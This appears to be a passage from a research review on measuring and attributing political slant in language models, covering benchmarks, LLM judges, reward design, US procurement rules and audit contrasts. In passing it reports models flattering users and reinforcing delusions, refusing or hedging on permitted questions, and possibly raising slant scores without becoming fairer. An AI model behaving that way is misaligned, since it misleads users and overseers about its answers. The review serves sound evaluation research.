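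The formula favours moderate parties. If a model writes a balanced text on every issue, *b* is always zero, and *D* is the average strength of the party's positions. OpenAI's model nearly fits this case, since most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 issues. It was equally close to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, at 1.52, but that may only mean that these parties gave fewer emphatic answers than the others.

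The neutral prompts also seem to have encouraged agreement. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, even though these proposals included leaving the EU, leaving NATO and allowing nuclear weapons on Swedish territory. In the paper's example, the "neutral" prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

Asking a model about two politically opposed proposals helps to separate a tendency to agree from a political opinion. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act.

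| | Third legal gender | Repeal of the Act | Tendency to agree | Conservative lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | −0.46 | 1.92 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| Average of the other five | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 |

The last two columns estimate each model's tendency to agree with the prompt (half the sum of the first two columns) and its political lean (half the difference). These estimates are approximate because the two proposals are not exact opposites. On average, the models other than Grok supported both proposals about equally, so they showed a tendency to agree but almost no political lean. Grok had a similar tendency to agree, but also leaned strongly conservative. It also took more conservative positions than the other models on several migration and crime proposals.

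Measured slant also depends on the comparison group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models and American voters on one scale, calculated from answers to 46 survey questions. Strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about 4.2, and every model fell on the Democratic side. The models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges.

### Why the tests disagree

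Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired prompts on newer models, including four that the *Washington Post* also tested. They also measured Sentiment Consistency, their term for whether a model uses the same tone and framing for matched topics such as socialism and capitalism.

| Model | Even-handedness, Anthropic's prompts | Sentiment Consistency | Only left-leaning arguments, *Washington Post* |
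|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are one point apart on even-handedness and 73 points apart in the *Post*'s test. These results are compatible because the even-handedness test uses paired prompts to measure how well a model argues for each side on request, while the *Post*'s test uses open questions to measure which arguments it offers when the user has not chosen a side. A model can do well on the first test and still favor one side on the second.

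Students who have to defend an assigned position in a debate need equal help whichever side they are given, while a voter who asks an open question about taxes needs a balanced answer. A 90% score for even-handedness gives little assurance of that balance. The two properties diverged even within Anthropic's test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often, in 35% and 31% of their answers, but differed by 28 points on even-handedness.

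Another part of the disagreement comes from how strict each test is. Sentiment Consistency draws on a list of 38 manipulation techniques, such as selective evidence and presenting extreme examples as typical, so very few pairs of long answers will match on all of them. Anthropic likewise notes that each criterion added to its own test would make the test harder for models to pass.

The type of text also matters. In Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish tasks, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly took the left's side in the *Post*'s test. Many of the Swedish tasks asked for reports, summaries and analyses, which usually cover several views. The models, languages and topics also differed, so it is unclear from the two studies which difference mattered most.

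Most of these tests also use a single prompt in a fresh conversation, so they miss effects that build up over time. For example, Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT shifted slightly towards the user's own party when its memory was on.

### Language models as judges

People cannot read 148,000 texts, so most of these tests rely on LLM judges. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when judging even-handedness, while human raters agreed 85% of the time in a similar evaluation. The company concludes that models judge more consistently than people.

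That conclusion depends on how often the judges would agree by chance. Across the six models, about 90% of pairs counted as even-handed. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. Cohen's κ is then

$$\kappa=\frac{0.92-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.56$$

If the human raters had passed half of the pairs, chance agreement would have been 50% and their 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70, making them more consistent than the models. Without the raters' pass rate, the two percentages are not enough to determine whether the raters or the models were more consistent.

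When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, its grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and did not do the task, whereas Claude failed such pairs. The two judges applied different standards of even-handedness, so a developer could raise a model's score by choosing the more lenient judge.

Model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, so some studies compare their ratings with people's. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three people and three models rate the same 200 answers. The median human and median model ratings correlated at 0.85 and fell on the same side of neutral in 80.5% of cases. Pairs of human raters correlated less strongly, at 0.77, but this comparison favors the models because a median of three ratings contains less random error than a single rating. *When Agreement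 Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes the same problem in software tasks, where comparing model judges with pooled human labels often makes the models appear to match or surpass people.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a weaker result, with a correlation of 0.63 between the average scores of three LLM judges and those of three people. The test was deliberately hard, using 100 answers from the condition in which the judges agreed least with each other. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 texts for a human check of their classifier but have not completed the check, so the classifier's error rate in their Swedish results is still unknown.

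Judges may also make the same errors, in which case adding more judges does not help. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. Judges with this fault would find a left-leaning slant in balanced answers. The direction of the error varies, however, as the models that Ceron and colleagues used to classify training data recognised right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones.

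Hall objects above all to developers using their own models as judges. A model may miss a slant it shares, and his team found that LLM ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves, even if the grades are correct.

Anthropic's results show no obvious favouritism, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked Gemini and Grok above both Claude models. Self-grading can still distort a test less visibly. If Claude's training and the judge's instructions are based on the same idea of balance, Claude will score well whether or not readers share that idea.

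Outside researchers can avoid part of this problem. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, Claude judged only models from other companies. The researchers then repeated the scoring with a judge from another model family, hid the countries' names from the judge, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judge's scores. The two judges produced consistent rankings, and hiding the names changed the scores only slightly. Hiding the names is a particularly useful check because a judge cannot easily favour a country without knowing which country an answer is about.

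### Training a model to score well

A developer can also reward a model during training for scoring well on these measures, but the model may then raise its score without becoming fairer. Phan and colleagues report that training for balanced tone alone makes a model more likely to hedge, while training for helpfulness alone teaches it to adopt whatever slant the prompt suggests.

They therefore trained for both at once. When a prompt tests for balance, the reward is

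$$r=r_{\text{balance}}\times r_{\text{helpfulness}}$$

An answer with no helpfulness reward gets no total reward, however balanced it is. If the program added the two rewards instead, a balanced refusal would still get some reward. Other prompts in the same training run rewarded helpfulness directly.

Training Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on only about 1,000 prompts raised its Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score on the same matched topics from 51.6% to 95.1%. Its score on Anthropic's paired prompts rose from 82% to 98%, above every leading model in the comparison.

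Different models judged the answers during training and in the final test, so the gains do not come only from exploiting one judge's quirks. But both judges used the same list of manipulation techniques, and a model could learn to avoid those techniques while slanting its answers in other ways. Anthropic's prompts are a more independent check, but they test only whether the model helps both political sides equally. The training also made the model's policy preferences somewhat more centrist, though this was not its main aim. A survey of readers from both parties would show whether the answers also seem less slanted to people.

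Phan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace the training. They gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, which raised the Sentiment Consistency score but lowered the helpfulness score by about as much.

The feedback that developers train on may be slanted. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, simulated this by training Llama 3.1 8B on articles with four editorial slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. In one version, each training prompt included a label naming the article's slant. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

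The model trained with correct labels scored 64.8% on Anthropic's paired prompts. Without labels it scored 49.8%, and with randomly shuffled labels 49.4%, so the meaning of the labels mattered and not just the extra text. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the correct labels reversed a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted training. Harris and colleagues treat the result as provisional, partly because the judge and the model that wrote the training articles were both Claude models. The method also requires a developer to know the slant of each training example, which is difficult if the raters do not recognise their own slant.

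### What US procurement rules require

American companies now have a commercial reason to measure slant. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

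Agencies must include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models, according to the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Government Executive (2025) reported that they must also modify existing contracts to comply. Vendors must give agencies enough information to judge whether a model meets the principles (Washington Examiner, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

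The two principles set no passing score and do not specify which method of measurement to use. GPT-5.5 would therefore appear neutral to an agency that used paired prompts but slanted to one that counted arguments. The ban on intentional encoding also depends on the developer's intent, which tests of a model's answers cannot measure.

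## How to tell which source caused a bias

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a carbon tax with three paragraphs on the tax's benefits and one sentence on its costs. Most of the text the model learned from may favour the tax, a filter may have blocked drafts with harsher criticism, or the user may have written "climate emergency" in the question. Any of these could explain the slant, and an auditor can't tell which by reading the answer closely. The auditor has to change one of these factors, hold the others fixed and measure whether the slant changes.

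### Five contrasts

| Contrast | Held fixed | Source it isolates | What still confounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model against post-trained model | Pretraining corpus, model size | Post-training, including trained refusals | Base models follow instructions poorly, and some have already seen example dialogues |
| Downloaded weights against hosted service | The weights, if the host runs the same ones | The host's filters and hidden prompt | Hosts differ in version, settings and length limits |
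| System prompt on against off | Weights, filters, question | The system prompt | The published prompt may be incomplete or out of date |
| One wording against another | Everything on the provider's side | Prompt framing | The new words may change the meaning or trigger a filter |
| Retrained model against original | Model design, later training | The text added or removed | Any extra training changes a model, and small models may differ from large ones |

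Only retraining changes the pretraining text. Waight and colleagues addressed the main confound in retraining by training versions of Llama 2 on equal amounts of different Chinese text. When none of the five contrasts is available, researchers have to infer the source of a bias indirectly, as Pan and Xu did by comparing languages and topics.

### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026) used the first contrast in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, comparing the base and post-trained versions of seven small open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each model read short invented disputes, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably.

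Preferences here are measured in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, close to even odds. The post-trained version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. After post-training, all three Western models moved away from China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. A pattern at least this uneven would arise by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

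Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. The result for Qwen is strong evidence that post-training can create such a bias, but the neutral base models are harder to interpret. A base model that picked A or B without taking in the story would also score close to zero once the researchers averaged over both orders. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings that a forced choice does not bring out. The base models' neutrality would be more convincing if the researchers added disputes with an obvious culprit, and the models identified the culprit but still showed no preference between countries.

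The label "base model" can also mislead. The base version of GLM 4 had strong preferences between countries, and post-training reduced them, which is the opposite of the pattern in the other six models. Bladon and Bent suspect that the developer had already trained this base version on instructions.

Other evidence points to pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that most base models' policy stances already matched their corpora, and extra pretraining on Chinese state news made Llama 2 more favourable to China. These findings are compatible with the result for Qwen, because a model may learn clear positions on welfare or migration from its corpus without learning to favour one side consistently in invented border incidents. The source of a bias may therefore differ by topic, even within one model.

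### Downloaded weights and hosted services

*R1dacted* (2025) applied the second contrast to QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model censored little when the researchers ran it themselves, but refused much more on the official website. Something in the website's service other than the model's weights probably caused the difference, though the researchers could not see what.

Technical differences between hosts can look like content filtering. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), companies that host the same open model differ in how much text they accept, how they report errors and which features they support. A host that cuts off a long prompt may return a useless answer that looks like a deflection. An auditor can test for this by sending non-political questions of the same length as the political ones. If only the political questions fail, a length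 limit cannot be the cause.

### Why API results do not carry over to products

With closed models, the closest available comparison is between the API and the consumer product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven chatbot systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. They sent each question to the web interface and the closest matching API model within seconds of each other, and repeated this five times. Every question went into a new conversation with memory off. They also switched off web search or, where they couldn't, told the model not to use it.

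Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the web interface. Repeated runs through the API also agreed more often on whether an answer was right (96.9% of comparisons, versus 94.8% for the web interface). On BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, the APIs answered 93.3% of questions correctly and the web interfaces 91.1%. This does not prove that the web interfaces are more prejudiced, because the study reports only accuracy, not whether the wrong answers followed a stereotype.

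The gap between API and web results was largest for sycophancy. The test used 100 pairs of posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly. Readers had sided with the writer of one post in each pair, and the other was a version rewritten to put the writer at fault. A model failed if it took the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of pairs through the API and 44.2% on the web.

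Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the web results by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. Copies were available for five of the systems.

| Pairs passed on the sycophancy test | API | API with system prompt | Web interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
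| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The copied system prompts changed the results a great deal, but only GPT 5.4 Thinking came close to its web score, and Claude Opus 4.6 moved further from its own. Across all nine benchmarks, the average absolute gap between API and web scores only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or outdated, so the real ones could still explain part of the gap. Changing temperature and similar sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy in the two benchmarks tested.

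A ranking of models by API score may not hold for the products. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52. Some of this disagreement is noise, because on several benchmarks the seven systems scored within a few points of each other.

The hardest problem is matching model versions. Companies generally do not reveal which version produced an answer on their website, so part of the gap between website and API answers may come from comparing different models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used two API models that OpenAI has offered as matches for ChatGPT. Another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania, in 14 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and access route. Two research assistants scored every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for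 helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

| Average intensity per turn | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than it was in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 looked slightly better. The difference for GPT-4o is well outside the margin of error. For GPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviour is smaller than its standard error, so the change of direction is less certain than it appears in the table.

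The same study shows how a model update can look like an effect of the interface. In a test from August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release, the API model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, the API model of the same name showed much more helpful than harmful behaviour. An auditor who had tested the API in August and ChatGPT in October would have wrongly attributed the improvement to ChatGPT's interface. Sending requests to both at the same time, as Wang and colleagues did, prevents this mistake.

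The timing of a change can help locate the cause of a bias. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about "genetic interests" from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the website averaged 33.2 and ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, the average was 71.0 and almost all the ratings were identical. The API average stayed at 24.8. The change was therefore specific to the website, perhaps a system prompt or a different model under the same name.

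These gaps between API and web ratings have no consistent direction, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim at 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web, while Grok 4.1 Fast rated it at 75.0 through the API and 5.5 on the web. Most of Grok's web answers were just a zero, which Scarso and colleagues interpret as a malfunction. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web runs but rated it at 25 every time through the API.

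Using people's own accounts adds another confound, because their chatbots could draw on stored memories. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' answers to psychological questionnaires, and its web answers came from 15 participants' regular chatbots. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory avoided this confound by switching memory on and off within each account.

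### Searching the training text for an answer's words

If a model's training corpus is public, an auditor can search it for the wording of a slanted answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose full training data is open. For one of these models, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

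The developers first sort every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. A program can then find any phrase without reading the whole corpus. It finds the longest passage starting at each token of an answer that also occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages made up of the least common tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

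A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the matching document may not have caused the answer. The same phrase may occur in many other documents, or the model may have assembled it from similar text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites earlier work in which models completed texts word for word without having seen them in that exact form.

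Finding no match proves even less. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which uses the same kind of index, treats its counts as a minimum because a different quotation mark or line break is enough to make the search miss a copy. The search also misses all paraphrases. *InfiniSearch* (2026) reduces this problem by splitting an answer into separate claims and searching for each one. On average, the documents it found were more relevant to the answer than those OLMoTrace found. Neither method can trace a bias that consists of what an answer leaves out, because there is no text to search for.

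### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how much less likely an answer would become if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. For an answer *a* and a training document *z*, the estimate is

$$I(z,a)=\nabla L(a)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *L* is the loss, and its gradient ∇*L* measures how the loss changes with each model parameter. If the gradients for *z* and *a* point the same way, learning the document also made the answer more likely. *H* describes how the gradients change as the parameters change, and corrects for parameters to which the loss is especially sensitive. Computing *H* exactly is impossible for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

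In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations against real retraining. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, or about a certain fact, and trained a second model without them. They kept only the test items that the original model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences were the likely cause of those errors. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence estimates were among those removed.

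For phrases like "there are few cars", the share of correct sentences was as high as 86%. For reflexives such as "himself", it was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the share was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in another, though many of the remaining sentences were related to the fact, for example by mentioning Paris without France. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and larger ones may behave differently. But a political slant is probably harder to trace than a fact, because thousands of documents can each contribute a little to it.

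Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied influence estimates to a real campaign in which volunteers made 125 edits to Wikipedia to add information about animal welfare. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then estimated which passages most affected its predictions on questions about animal welfare. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages all came from the campaign. On other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, about as many as expected by chance.

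This shows that influence estimates can identify text on a given topic. It is weak evidence about the campaign, because almost any passage on animal welfare would probably score higher than random Wikipedia text. A fairer comparison would use passages on the same topic by other editors. Another limitation is that Brazilek and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign, measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot tells its users.

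Influence estimates are therefore best for choosing which documents to test by retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. But confirming the estimates takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its estimates for grammar alone. Different methods can also identify different documents, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports the conclusion they want. Naming the method before running it would guard against this.

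### When two causes change each other's effect

Even an auditor with complete access to a model could not always tell how much of a slant came from each source. Suppose the auditor tests a model with and without a content filter, using a neutral and a leading version of the same question, and gets these slant scores.

| | Neutral wording | Leading wording | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
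| With the filter | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Effect of the filter | +0.10 | −0.05 | |

This could happen if the filter blocks answers that contain harsh criticism. With the neutral question, the blocked answers may be balanced ones that quote critics of both sides, so the remaining answers are more slanted overall. With the leading question, the blocked answers may be the most one-sided, so the remaining answers are less slanted.

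Together, the leading wording and the filter raise the slant from 0.10 to 0.25, an increase of 0.15. If the auditor changes the wording first, the wording adds 0.20 and the filter then subtracts 0.05. If the auditor adds the filter first, the filter adds 0.10 and the wording adds only 0.05. Wording therefore accounts for more than the whole increase or for a third of it, depending on the order. The auditor could average the two orders, which gives 0.125 for wording and 0.025 for the filter, but this is an accounting convention, and neither average is the effect measured in any actual condition.

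Reporting all four scores and which condition users face is more informative. If the product always has the filter on, a leading question adds 0.05 to the score for its users. An audit through an API that bypasses the filter would report an increase of 0.20.

Bladon and Bent found that asking in Chinese instead of English moved the base version of Qwen 2.5 slightly towards China, by 0.13, but the post-trained version away from China, by 0.99. They suggest that the post-trained model's English score was already too high to rise further, which could explain why the score didn't rise but not why it fell this much. Across the seven models in the study, post-training did not consistently strengthen or weaken the effect of Chinese, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

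### What outsiders cannot determine about closed models

Anyone can test how wording affects a closed model's answers, and users can often switch memory off. But outsiders usually have no base model to compare, no corpus to search and no way to turn off a website's filters or hidden prompt. If a closed model favours one party under every wording, they cannot tell whether it learned this from the web or from the people who rated its answers. If its behaviour changes overnight, they cannot tell whether the model or its instructions changed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar point about censorship, noting that researchers can separate DeepSeek-R1's trained refusals from its app's filters because the weights are public, but cannot do so in a closed system.

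Companies could easily make some of these changes. They could put a version number on every answer and keep a dated public log of changes to models, system prompts and filters, so that researchers could tell whether two tests examined the same setup. They could also disclose when a filter blocked or replaced an answer, which would help researchers separate the filter's effect from the model's. Wang and colleagues note that terms of service may forbid automated testing of company websites, but companies could permit it for research.

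A test version of the full product, with switches for the system prompt, search and filters, would let auditors make comparisons that now require open weights. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for API access that behaves as much like the chat interface as possible. Companies can reasonably object to a public off switch for filters, since people could use it to get dangerous instructions, but they could limit the switch to approved auditors and to political or social questions.

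Identifying the role of pretraining requires the most access, because auditors would need the base model and a way to search the corpus. The company would not have to publish the corpus. It could run the searches itself with OLMoTrace, which works for any model whose provider has the full training data. But a search would only show which text the model was trained on. To find out whether a body of text caused a slant, the company would have to retrain a smaller model without that text and let outsiders choose the questions.
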